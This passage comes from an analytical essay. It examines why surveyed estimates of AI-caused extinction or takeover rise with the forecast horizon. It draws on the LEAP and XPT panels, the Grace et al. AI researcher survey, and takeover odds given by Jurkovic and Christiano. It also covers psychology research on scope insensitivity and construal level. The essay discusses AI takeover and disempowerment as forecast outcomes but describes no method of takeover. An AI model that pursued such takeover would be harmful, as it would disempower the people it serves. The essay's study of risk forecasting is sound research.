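The scenario answers are also reasonably consistent with the overall ones. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, which leaves 49% for the middle scenario. To match the overall medians, the middle scenario would need risks of about 0.1% by 2030, 1.2% by 2050 and 4.4% by 2100, all of which lie between the slow and rapid figures. The weights are only approximate because, as *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out, the question asked what share of panellists would later choose each scenario, not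 how likely the scenario was.

### People who expect powerful AI soon

If the model is right, people with short timelines should expect a large part of the century's risk to fall in the next few years. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, surveyed attendees. The published results cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median dates were 2030 for a 25% chance of AGI and 2033 for a 50% chance.

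The survey didn't ask about risk by 2030, but the model gives a rough prediction. If these respondents thought AGI was almost certain by 2100, their implied estimate of the risk if AGI arrives was about 25%. With a 25% chance of AGI by 2030, their risk estimate for 2030 should be about 6% and should rise only fourfold by 2100. Any delay between AGI's arrival and disaster would lower the 2030 figure and make the rise steeper.

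The survey also found a weak correlation of −0.25 between the AGI date and the risk estimate, so people who expected AGI sooner tended to see somewhat more risk. The model predicts a weak correlation for risk by 2100 because every respondent's 50% date for AGI fell between 2027 and 2045, early enough that AGI would nearly always arrive well before the end of the century. The correlation should be stronger for risk by 2030.

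These respondents' estimates are a poor guide to how high the risk is, because people rarely end up leading work on existential risk unless they already think it is serious. Permanent disempowerment also includes outcomes in which few people die, and one respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. This selection affects the shape of the curve less, because a higher estimate of the risk if advanced AI arrives raises the figures for every date.

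Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks, has published estimates for two near dates. In a November 2026 letter to his family, he wrote that unless developers substantially slow down, the chance that AI destroys or disempowers humanity before the end of 2030 is comparable to a coin toss (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*). He also saw a 5–20% chance that people would be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027 because an AI system had taken over or everyday life had been badly disrupted. Jurkovic presents these as personal estimates and has acknowledged that he sees higher risks than many of his peers.

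Jurkovic's estimate is already 50% by 2030, so it can at most double by 2100. The curve is therefore nearly flat over the period when the LEAP experts' median rises 17-fold. It rises steeply between 2027 and 2030, even though the 2027 figure covers a wider range of outcomes.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gives estimates that follow the same pattern. In Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He meant AI so much better than humans at almost everything that people would have little chance of controlling it. He said the chance of an AI takeover within the year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. At lectures in Toronto a week earlier,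 he put the chance of takeover within three years near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026).

Christiano's one-year figures can be split into the chance that superintelligence arrives and the risk of takeover if it does. If the chance of arrival is one in three and superintelligence is the only route to takeover, a 10% overall risk of takeover implies a 30% risk given arrival. His answer for the full-speed case implies a higher risk given arrival. A takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, so his figures aren't directly comparable with LEAP's. But they show that his near-term estimate depends mainly on when he expects superintelligence to arrive.

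### Did risk estimates follow the timeline changes of 2026?

During 2026, some forecasters sharply shortened their AI timelines. If beliefs about AI progress drive risk estimates, their risk estimates for 2030 should have risen, while their estimates for 2100 should have changed much less.

The largest published changes come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its AI 2027 scenario. In the spring, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

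The forecasts then changed a lot in three months. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by November. Simple extrapolations of recent trends put the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher" between July 2027 and mid-2028. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the best human team without AI.

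All the forecasters in the group now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development by a substantial amount. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would happen before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Other close observers changed their forecasts less or started from later dates. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is less likely than not. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. If the two agreed on how likely such AI would be to cause a catastrophe, their estimates of catastrophe risk by 2029 would differ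 by a factor of about two and a half. That is much smaller than the 35-fold difference between the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters for 2030.

LEAP's experts changed their expectations more gradually, though these were expectations about AI's impact rather than the date of AGI. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity, 9 to agriculture and 10 to the rise of humans. The mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Nearly three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

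The panel may still have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

It is harder to establish whether estimates of catastrophe risk moved with these timelines. Christiano's did. He told Patel that the danger had gone from hypothetical, at some point in the future, to "pretty severe" over the next 6–12 months. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that his reasons included hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. We would expect this change if his near-term estimate depended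 on timelines, but it is one person's account.

We don't yet know whether shorter AI timelines changed the LEAP panel's risk estimates. The panel's catastrophe survey closed five months before the AI Futures Project's large revision, and no earlier LEAP survey asked the same question. The XPT and LEAP experts gave similar medians for 2030, 0.35% and 0.3% respectively, but the surveys differ too much in their experts and starting dates to isolate any effect of shorter timelines.

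Repeating the LEAP question would be a strong test of whether expected AI progress explains why risk estimates rise with the forecast horizon. Suppose the experts raised their probability of dangerous AI by 2030 from 5% to 40%, and by 2100 from 80% to 95%, while the risk given arrival stayed at about 6%. In the simple version of the model, their estimate of catastrophe risk by 2030 would rise from 0.3% to 2.5%, and their estimate by 2100 from 5% to 5.9%. If their timelines shortened that much and the 2030 risk estimate stayed near 0.3%, it would be hard to argue that expected AI progress explains the rise with the horizon.

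### When people agree about arrival but not about risk

Timelines can't explain every disagreement about 2100. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people skeptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it for eight weeks in spring 2023. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

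The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that leaves the world economy or population tiny for at least a million years. Over the project, the skeptics' median estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Yet the groups gave similar probabilities that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group.

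Dividing each group's risk estimate by its estimated chance that very capable AI arrives gives the risk if it does arrive. That risk is about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned participants, roughly 170 times as high. So almost all the disagreement was about what happens after AI becomes very capable. The groups disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. They also started from different precedents. The skeptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans had led to the extinction of many large mammals.

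Some of the disagreement still concerned timing, but the timing of a later stage. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Some skeptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that many tasks would still require people. If dangerous AI means AI that has displaced humans in this way, the skeptics expected it about four centuries later than the concerned group did, even though they thought AI would outperform people at most cognitive work this century.

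The two groups' estimates were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms: extinction, a halving of the population through misaligned AI, or very low human well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the concerned group concentrated its probability before 2100, while the skeptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years.

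This fits the arrival-time model well. A group that expects AI to take over the main decisions in about 2450 should see little danger by 2100 and a lot by 3000. The skeptics' curve would then look like other people's curves from 2030 to 2100, stretched over centuries. But their rise from 0.12% to 30% doesn't reflect the longer horizon alone, because the longer question also counted outcomes that the shorter one left out. When the researchers asked about an event that kills more than 60% of humanity within five years before 2100, the median skeptic gave 1%, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe. The broader definition alone could therefore account for part of the rise.

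The skeptics might also have answered 30% because almost anything seems possible in a thousand years. At a constant yearly risk, a 30% chance over a thousand years implies about a 2.7% chance before 2100. That is far above 0.12% but closer to the 1% for mass death, and the thousand-year question also counted very low well-being, which could explain some of the gap. So the skeptics' answers could be consistent with each other, but they don't show whether the 30% came from reasoning about AI or from the length of the period.

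### The risk of counting the same intuition twice

The arrival-time model relies on people judging the risk given arrival separately from the overall risk, which they may not be able to do. Someone might begin with a vague sense that AI is worrying, turn it into a 5% risk by 2100, and then choose a chance of arrival and a risk given arrival that multiply to about 5%. The numbers would be consistent only because they all came from the same feeling. Similarly, a panellist who sees the slow and rapid scenarios together can tell which one should get the higher number.

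Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to putting any number on AI existential risk. He argues that nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a track record of predicting one, so stating a probability implies expertise that doesn't exist. He was criticizing Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, but the objection applies at least as much to the risk given arrival, the part of the model with the least evidence behind it.

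But the arrival part doesn't have to rest on intuition. Forecasts of AI capabilities can turn out wrong within a few years, as the AI Futures Project's did in 2026, and anyone will be able to check at the end of 2027 whether superhuman AI researchers exist. A forecaster with a good record on such questions deserves some trust about when the danger might begin, though not about how great it is. The risk given arrival cancels out of the multiple, so the steepness of the curve could be informative even if its height is mostly a guess.

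General worry and shorter timelines should also affect the risk curve differently. If worry makes someone five times as pessimistic, all their estimates should be about five times as high, and the curve should stay equally steep. Shorter timelines should raise the estimate for the nearest date by the largest factor. LEAP's scenario answers show some of both patterns. Rapid progress multiplies the estimated risk by 12.5 for 2030, as expected from shorter timelines, but by exactly five for both 2050 and 2100. The constant factor of five could come from a belief that rushed development is more dangerous, or from panellists applying the same proportional increase to both later dates.

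Individual answers would better test whether expected AI progress drives the risk curves. If it does, the panellists with the earliest AGI dates should have the flattest curves, whether they put the risk by 2100 at 1% or at 50%. LEAP asked about AGI dates in one survey and about catastrophe in the next, so panellists couldn't adjust the two sets of answers to each other on the same form.

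## Whether forecasters adjust enough for the length of the period

Steady yearly risk and expected AI progress can explain the rise in risk estimates only if forecasters can turn a belief about danger over time into a sensible number for each date. People are often bad at this. They can show scope insensitivity, which means giving nearly the same answer when the period or quantity asked about changes a lot. In a well-known example, people offered about as much money to save 2,000 migrating birds as to save 200,000.

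*Cognitive Biases*, a chapter from a forecasting course, shows how the same mistake can happen with time. It has readers estimate the probability of an earthquake of magnitude 4 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area in the next month, and then in the next year. If every month is equally risky, someone who answers 15% for the month should answer 86% for the year, because the chance of twelve months without such an earthquake is 0.85^12, or 14%. An answer of 40% for the year would be far too low, even though it might feel like a generous increase.

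Scope insensitivity would make long-range estimates too low relative to short-range ones, so it can't explain why AI risk estimates rise steeply with the horizon. If it affects them, the forecasters' underlying beliefs imply an even steeper rise than the published figures. Either the short-range or the long-range estimate could be wrong. Someone who gives 1% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 may have underestimated the risk over the century or overestimated it over the next few years.

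Adjusting too little for the length of the period could also hide a rise in the yearly risk. The LEAP experts' medians of 0.3% by 2030 and 5% by 2100 fit a constant yearly risk. But suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk doubles after 2030. Starting from 0.3%, the estimate for 2100 should be about 9%. If the forecaster moves only half the distance from 0.3% to 9%, the estimate will be 4.7%, and the forecaster would appear to believe that the yearly risk is constant.

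### Fixed impressions and mental shortcuts

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, suggest why people adjust too little. When asked for a probability, people may instead judge how prone something is to happen, which comes more naturally. They might decide, for example, that a government is aggressive and wants nuclear weapons. They then have to convert that impression into a number between 0 and 1, which is awkward because the impression has no units or upper limit.

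An aggressive government seems just as aggressive over 25 years as over five, so that impression gives people no reason to change their estimate when the period gets longer. They know they should raise it, but they anchor on their first number and don't adjust enough. An impression that AI is "fairly dangerous" could have the same effect, since it applies equally well to 2030 and 2100.

Tetlock and colleagues compare compounding, adding and averaging as ways to convert a yearly risk into a risk for the whole period. Compounding is correct if the risk is the same every year and each year is independent of the others. Adding and averaging are shortcuts. Their example is a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war over 100 years. The last column below applies the same methods to a yearly risk of 0.06% over 75 years, which is close to what the LEAP medians imply for AI catastrophe.

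| Method | 1% a year for 100 years | 0.06% a year for 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding | 63.4% | 4.4% |
| Adding | 100% | 4.5% |
| Averaging | 1% | 0.06% |

Adding yearly risks barely overstates the total when it is as small as the AI medians, but averaging them causes a much larger error. It gives a century the same risk as a single year, so the answer is the same however long the period is. Few people would average deliberately, but anyone who answers from a fixed impression of the risk makes the same error.

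A forecaster who starts with a five-year estimate that is much too high, and then barely raises it for 25 years, may still end up with a reasonable 25-year estimate because the two errors cancel out. A reasonable long-range estimate therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster adjusted enough for the length of the period.

### The forecasts of 1988 and 1997

Tetlock collected forecasts for the next 5, 10 and 25 years from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with at least one test explosion. The candidates were countries such as Pakistan, Iran and Brazil, plus any terrorist or other non-state group. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether countries' borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Four people in the 1988 group and eleven in the 1997 group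 counted as experts on nuclear proliferation.

The participants chose probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Under the instructions, answers were cumulative, so they could never fall as the period got longer, but participants decided how fast the risk should rise. Most people finished the nuclear questions in about an hour, roughly three minutes per candidate.

The participants took the length of the period into account. Their average forecast rose by 4 percentage points when the period lengthened from 5 to 10 years, and by another 8 points when it lengthened from 10 to 25 years. But because everyone saw all three periods and the instructions explained cumulative risk, this was an easier test than asking separate groups about different periods.

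Tetlock and colleagues then checked whether the forecasts followed the compounding rule. From each person's five-year forecast, they calculated what compounding and adding would imply for 10 and 25 years, then measured how far the actual answers were from each. For someone who answered 20%, 50% and 80% for 5, 10 and 25 years, compounding gives 36% and 67% for the later two, so the answers are off by 14 and 13 percentage points. Adding gives 40% and 100%, which are off by 10 and 20 points. Across all the forecasts, the average distance was 8 points for compounding and 10 for adding.

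This doesn't show that people were compounding. Adding always gives the higher number, so the answers of anyone who adjusts too little will be closer to compounding than to adding. Someone who answers 10%, 10% and 20%, hardly adjusting, is on average 15 points from compounding and 20 points from adding. An average distance of 8 points is also large when the 10- and 25-year forecasts averaged only about 15%.

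When people gave a five-year forecast of 10% or more, most of their forecasts for longer periods were lower than compounding would imply. The proliferation experts came closest to compounding. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people may have stuck too close to their first number, or that compounding may be the wrong standard because the true risk changes over time. They reject the second explanation for 1997 to 2022.

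For borders, at least, it seems to have been right on average to raise the estimate for a longer period by less than compounding implies. Borders changed in 10% of the cases within five years. Compounding that rate would give 41% within 25 years, but the actual figure was 23%. Some borders were much less stable than others, and once the unstable ones had changed, fewer changes remained.

The same thing can happen with a single forecaster. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a government has secretly decided to build a bomb. If it has, the chance of a test is 50% in each five-year period until one happens. If it hasn't, there will never be a test. The forecaster should then answer 10% for five years, 15% for ten and 19% for 25. Compounding from 10% would give 19% for ten years and 41% for 25, so the forecaster would look badly scope insensitive on Tetlock and colleagues'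 measure even though their reasoning is sound.

The coarse scale is also a problem. Participants had to round to the nearest 10%, so anything below 5% became zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. Someone who believed the five-year risk was 6% had to enter 10%. At a steady rate, 6% over five years becomes 27% over 25, which rounds to 30%. But the researchers would have compared that answer with 41%, the 25-year equivalent of 10% over five years. Since these events are rare, more of the 10% answers probably reflected beliefs below 10% than above it. Rounding alone would then make some careful forecasters seem to have adjusted too little.

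So the participants probably did adjust too little, but the study can't show by how much.

### Nuclear war over a century

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years, which are horizons closer to those in the AI surveys. The table compares each group's average answers with the figures from compounding its 10-year average.

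| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation experts' answers | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Compounding from 5% | 5% | 12% | 23% | 40% |
| Other forecasters' answers | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| Compounding from 13% | 13% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

The experts' average estimates are very close to what a constant yearly risk would give. The other forecasters' estimate for the century is little more than half of what their 10-year estimate would imply at a constant yearly risk. Scope insensitivity would produce this pattern.

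The contrast is probably less sharp than it looks, because these are averages of very different opinions. Suppose a quarter of a group gives a 52% chance of nuclear war within ten years and the rest give zero, so the group's average is 13%. Compounding that average over 100 years gives about 75%. But if each person compounds their own estimate perfectly, the group's average for 100 years will be only about 25%, because the people who answered zero stay at zero. The non-experts disagreed with each other far more than the experts did about the 10-year risk, so this effect could explain a good part of their shortfall. The comparison also relies on only 11 experts.

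The two groups gave nearly the same estimate for the century, but the non-experts' 10-year estimate was more than twice the experts'. The experts' curve is steeper because they saw less danger in the near future. The XPT's AI experts likewise disagreed far more about extinction by 2030 than by 2100.

### Do superforecasters avoid the problem?

Psychologists have found that people tend to underestimate how quickly risk builds up over time. Tetlock and colleagues call this tendency "well-replicated", citing work by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues from 1993 and by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman from 1983. Superforecasters seem to be less prone to it than most people.

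The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Each year, the project called its most accurate 2% "superforecasters". *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) discusses research in which the project asked some forecasters how likely the Assad regime in Syria was to fall within three months, and others how likely it was to fall within six. Nobody saw both questions. Kahneman had predicted that the length of the period would make little difference, because people would weigh the arguments for and against the regime's fall and ignore the deadline.

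He was right about the ordinary forecasters, who gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. Those answers imply that if the regime survived the first three months, it had less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three. At a steady rate, 40% over three months would become 64% over six. The superforecasters gave 15% and 24%. That is slightly below the 28% a steady rate would produce, but the difference could easily reflect a belief that the regime was in the most danger at the start. The Syrian question is an extreme case. On other questions, ordinary forecasters did give higher probabilities for longer periods, but the increases were too small.

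Superforecasters also do better on some artificial problems. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) used laboratory tasks to study whether superforecasters' judgments are coherent (consistent with the rules of probability) as well as accurate. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Kokotajlo (2019) quotes Mellers as saying that some superforecasters make the standard errors, but much less often than other people.

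Kokotajlo notes that the tournament's questions mostly covered periods of one month to one year. Distinguishing three months from six is very different from distinguishing eight years from 78, and nobody has lived through several 78-year periods. The XPT offers a partial check. Its superforecasters' median forecasts for nuclear catastrophe imply a nearly constant yearly risk up to 2050 and a somewhat lower one after that. Scope insensitivity might explain the drop, but so might an expectation that nuclear risk will fall.

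If the superforecasters can adjust a nuclear risk for the length of the period, they can presumably do the same for AI. Their AI estimates rise much faster than the added years would justify, so they must have had some other reason, good or bad, for raising them. Seeing all three dates probably also helped them adjust. A survey that gives different people different periods relies much more on each person's sense of time.

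### AI extinction with and without a deadline

The largest test of this kind on AI risk comes from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. The survey randomly gave each participant one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". No one saw more than one version:

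- 1,321 people estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause this, with no date given.
- 655 people answered the same question with the words "within the next 100 years" added.
- 661 people estimated the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause it, again with no date.

The median was 5% both with and without the 100-year limit. The mean was 16.2% without the limit and 14.4% with it. Because the answers varied widely, sampling error means the true difference between the means could be anywhere from zero to about four points.

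One possible explanation is scope insensitivity. A hundred years is short compared with the whole future of the species, yet excluding everything after 2123 hardly changed the answers. Perhaps the respondents answered from a general feeling about AI and extinction and paid little attention to the deadline.

Respondents may instead have thought that nearly all the danger would come within a century. Taken at face value, the two means put about 89% of the risk before the deadline. That would make sense if respondents expected very powerful AI fairly soon and thought it would either cause a disaster within a few decades or prove manageable. The survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If the danger begins then, a 2123 deadline excludes little of it.

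But the survey also asked some participants when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and that combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. If the danger begins only then, roughly half of it should fall after the 100-year limit, and the mean with that limit should be about 8%, but it was 14.4%. So whether the respondents' answers about extinction fit their timelines depends on which timeline one uses, even though the two milestones sound almost the same.

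Answers to the question about losing control are a reason to doubt that respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues calculated carefully. Human inability to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause should be no more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet respondents gave it a higher probability, with a mean of 19.4% and a median of 10%. Naming a specific danger, which should have lowered the answers if it affected them at all, therefore changed them more than excluding everything after 2123 did.

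Still, the belief that the risk falls within the century is enough to explain why the deadline had little effect. Most of these forecasters expect transformative AI much sooner than that, so a 100-year limit is a poor test of scope insensitivity. It would be more worrying if a 10-year limit had also produced a median of 5%.

For these researchers, an undated estimate is a fair substitute for a 100-year one, but the survey gives no evidence that it can replace an estimate by 2030 or 2050. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) adapted the survey's undated question for people at a Harvard book talk, adding the assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% range. Because the question gave no date, people who chose that range may have been thinking of the next ten years or the next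 two hundred.

Giving randomly chosen groups limits of 10, 30 and 100 years would distinguish between the two explanations much better. The existing data could also help, because many of the same researchers said when they expected machines to outperform people at every task. The 100-year limit should make almost no difference to the answers of those who expect this before 2050, but should sharply lower the answers of those who expect it after 2100. If the limit made just as little difference to the second group, scope insensitivity would be the better explanation.

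## Psychological distance: what the construal-level experiments show

People who adjust too little for the length of a period give estimates that rise too slowly with the date. Distance could also distort estimates by changing how people picture the future. Someone thinking about AI in 2030 may have particular companies, products and laws in mind, but may picture 2100 as little more than a world full of powerful machines. If the vaguer picture makes a catastrophe seem more or less likely, estimates will change with the horizon for reasons unrelated to AI.

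The best-known account of how this might happen is construal-level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope began testing in the 1990s. A construal is a mental picture of an event, and its level is how abstract or concrete the picture is. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, give the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love. The day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. According to the theory, people picture an event more abstractly the more distant it is in time, space, social relation or likelihood.

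The theory is relevant to AI forecasts only if distance makes people think more abstractly and abstract thinking changes the probabilities they give. Psychologists have tested both links, and the first now looks much weaker than it did ten years ago.

### Does distance make people think more abstractly?

In Liberman and Trope's best-known experiment, from 1998, 32 people imagined doing 19 everyday activities, some tomorrow and others next year. For each activity, they chose between a description of how someone does it and a description of why, which counted as more abstract. For "locking a door", the choices were "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". Each person's score was the number of abstract descriptions they chose. The activities came from a 25-item questionnaire called the Behavior Identification Form. Liberman and Trope left out six, such as joining the army, that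 they thought unsuitable for their participants.

The people who imagined next year chose more abstract descriptions. The two groups' averages differed by 0.92 standard deviations (d = 0.92), a standard deviation being the usual measure of how much individual scores vary. But with only 32 participants the estimate was very imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.18, about the size psychologists conventionally call small, to 1.66.

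Calderon and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,941 people, as part of a four-experiment project involving 78 laboratories and 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions. People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, and people who imagined tomorrow chose 9.09. The difference is about a third of one description (d = 0.08), which is 9% as large as the original effect.

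The other three experiments used the same questionnaire to test spatial distance, social distance and likelihood. The spatial experiment repeated a 2006 study in which students imagined moving into an apartment near their own city or thousands of miles away. The researchers found no suitable study to repeat for the other two, so they adapted the existing designs.

| Kind of distance | Near version | Far version | Original d | Replication d | Plausible range (95%) |
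|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow | Next year | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Space | Apartment by one's own city | Apartment by a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Social relation | A person like oneself | A person unlike oneself | – | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |
| Likelihood | A friend has a 95% chance of getting a job and moving | The friend has a 5% chance | – | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

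Only time had an effect in the predicted direction that sampling error could not easily explain, and the range for that effect nearly reached zero. The likelihood result was unsurprising because Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) had already failed to reproduce an effect of likelihood on abstraction in *Subjective Likelihood and the Construal Level of Future Events*.

Social distance had the opposite effect to the one predicted, because of a flaw in the questionnaire. People find most of its abstract descriptions more positive than the concrete ones, and participants seem to have picked the more positive description for someone like themselves. When Calderon and colleagues corrected for this, the social effect disappeared (d = 0.006). The same correction slightly raised the effect of time, to d = 0.12, so the flaw may have hidden a little of it.

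The original studies probably found much larger effects because their samples were small; the flaw doesn't explain the difference. The median earlier experiment on distance and abstraction had 70 participants, whereas reliably detecting a d of 0.08 takes about 4,900. A study of 70 people will detect an effect that small only by luck, and will then greatly overestimate it. If journals publish mainly the studies that detect an effect, the published evidence will look much stronger than it should. A 2015 review of the published experiments found an average effect of about 0.5 for temporal distance. Calderon and colleagues cite a 2024 reanalysis that corrected the same review's data for this kind of bias and found an average close to zero across all kinds of distance.

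*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a reply in the same journal, defends the theory by faulting the replication. It argues that many participants weren't paying attention, that some weren't native speakers of the language they were tested in, and that some translations lost the intended meaning. It also calls some of the distance instructions weak or confusing. The reply includes a reanalysis of part of the data and a new replication, and both show an effect of temporal distance.

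The data help assess two of these complaints. In the temporal experiment, 21.5% of participants couldn't correctly say afterwards when the activities were supposed to happen, which is a lot for a study about the effect of timing. Excluding them left the effect at 0.08, although the plausible range then included zero. If bad translations were to blame, results might have differed by country or language, but Calderon and colleagues didn't find that they did.

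The complaint about weak instructions is harder to dismiss. Participants read that the activities would take place "next year" and then went through the list. A separate check showed that next year feels much further away than tomorrow, but the people who answered it came from one of the other experiments. It therefore doesn't show that participants in the temporal experiment had the distance in mind as they chose.

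In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood used a more careful procedure. They asked students at the University of California, Davis to imagine their lives either one day or one year ahead. Each student had to pick the correct calendar date and then imagine that time for a full minute before starting the questionnaire. The researchers had published their analysis plan in advance, including rules for excluding people who got the date wrong. Among the 485 students who remained, those thinking a year ahead chose 13.88 abstract descriptions out of 25 on average, and those thinking a day ahead chose 12.60. The effect size was 0.28, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.46.

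This is decent evidence that distance in time has some effect when people really think about it, but it comes from a single university. Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that other results are messier. Their pilot studies were inconsistent, and an unpublished 2009 experiment with 897 participants, larger than theirs, found that distance made people choose slightly *fewer* abstract descriptions.

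Replication results are worse in the wider literature. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, reports attempts to repeat 20 randomly selected studies of the theory with samples two and a half times as large as the originals, of which 19 failed. The random selection matters because critics who choose which studies to repeat could pick the weakest.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, a second commentary on the multilab project, suggests revising the theory as evidence accumulates instead of declaring it a success or a failure. For AI forecasts, a rough estimate of the effect is enough. The effect of distance in time on abstraction is probably between 0 and 0.3, and the original estimate of 0.92 is almost certainly far too high.

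The questionnaire covers only the part of the theory's idea of abstraction that concerns whether people think about why or how they do something. When researchers told people to imagine events more abstractly or more concretely, their scores differed by 1.42, so the questionnaire does detect when people think more abstractly. But telling people that something happens next year barely makes them think more abstractly.

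### Does abstract thinking change probabilities?

The evidence for the second link comes mainly from Cheryl Wakslak and Trope's 2009 paper, *The Effect of Construal Level on Subjective Probability Estimates*. They used several methods to put people into an abstract or concrete frame of mind, then asked them to estimate probabilities, such as how likely a man looking through his mail was to find a credit-card offer. People in the abstract frame of mind gave lower probabilities, even when the task that put them there was unrelated to the events they judged.

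Wakslak and Trope's explanation is that people usually know few details about unlikely events and so think about them abstractly. Over time, they learn to associate abstract thinking with unlikelihood. When something else makes them think abstractly, the event they are judging seems less likely.

Lermer, Streicher and colleagues (2016), in *Thinking Concretely Increases the Perceived Likelihood of Risks*, extended the idea to estimates of the risk of death. Their participants were students and alumni of a Bavarian university. One group named a broader category for each of 30 words (for "flower", say, "plant"), another named a narrower one ("rose"), and a third skipped the task. Everyone then estimated the chance that a person in Germany would die within a year from each of several causes, such as a heart attack or a concussion, and from any cause.

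The group that had named broader categories gave lower estimates on average than the group that had named narrower ones. Their estimates were therefore more accurate for very rare causes of death, which people tend to overestimate, and less accurate for common ones, which people tend to underestimate. In a second study, with 115 people estimating their own risk of dying, the effect was weaker and not statistically significant for most individual causes.

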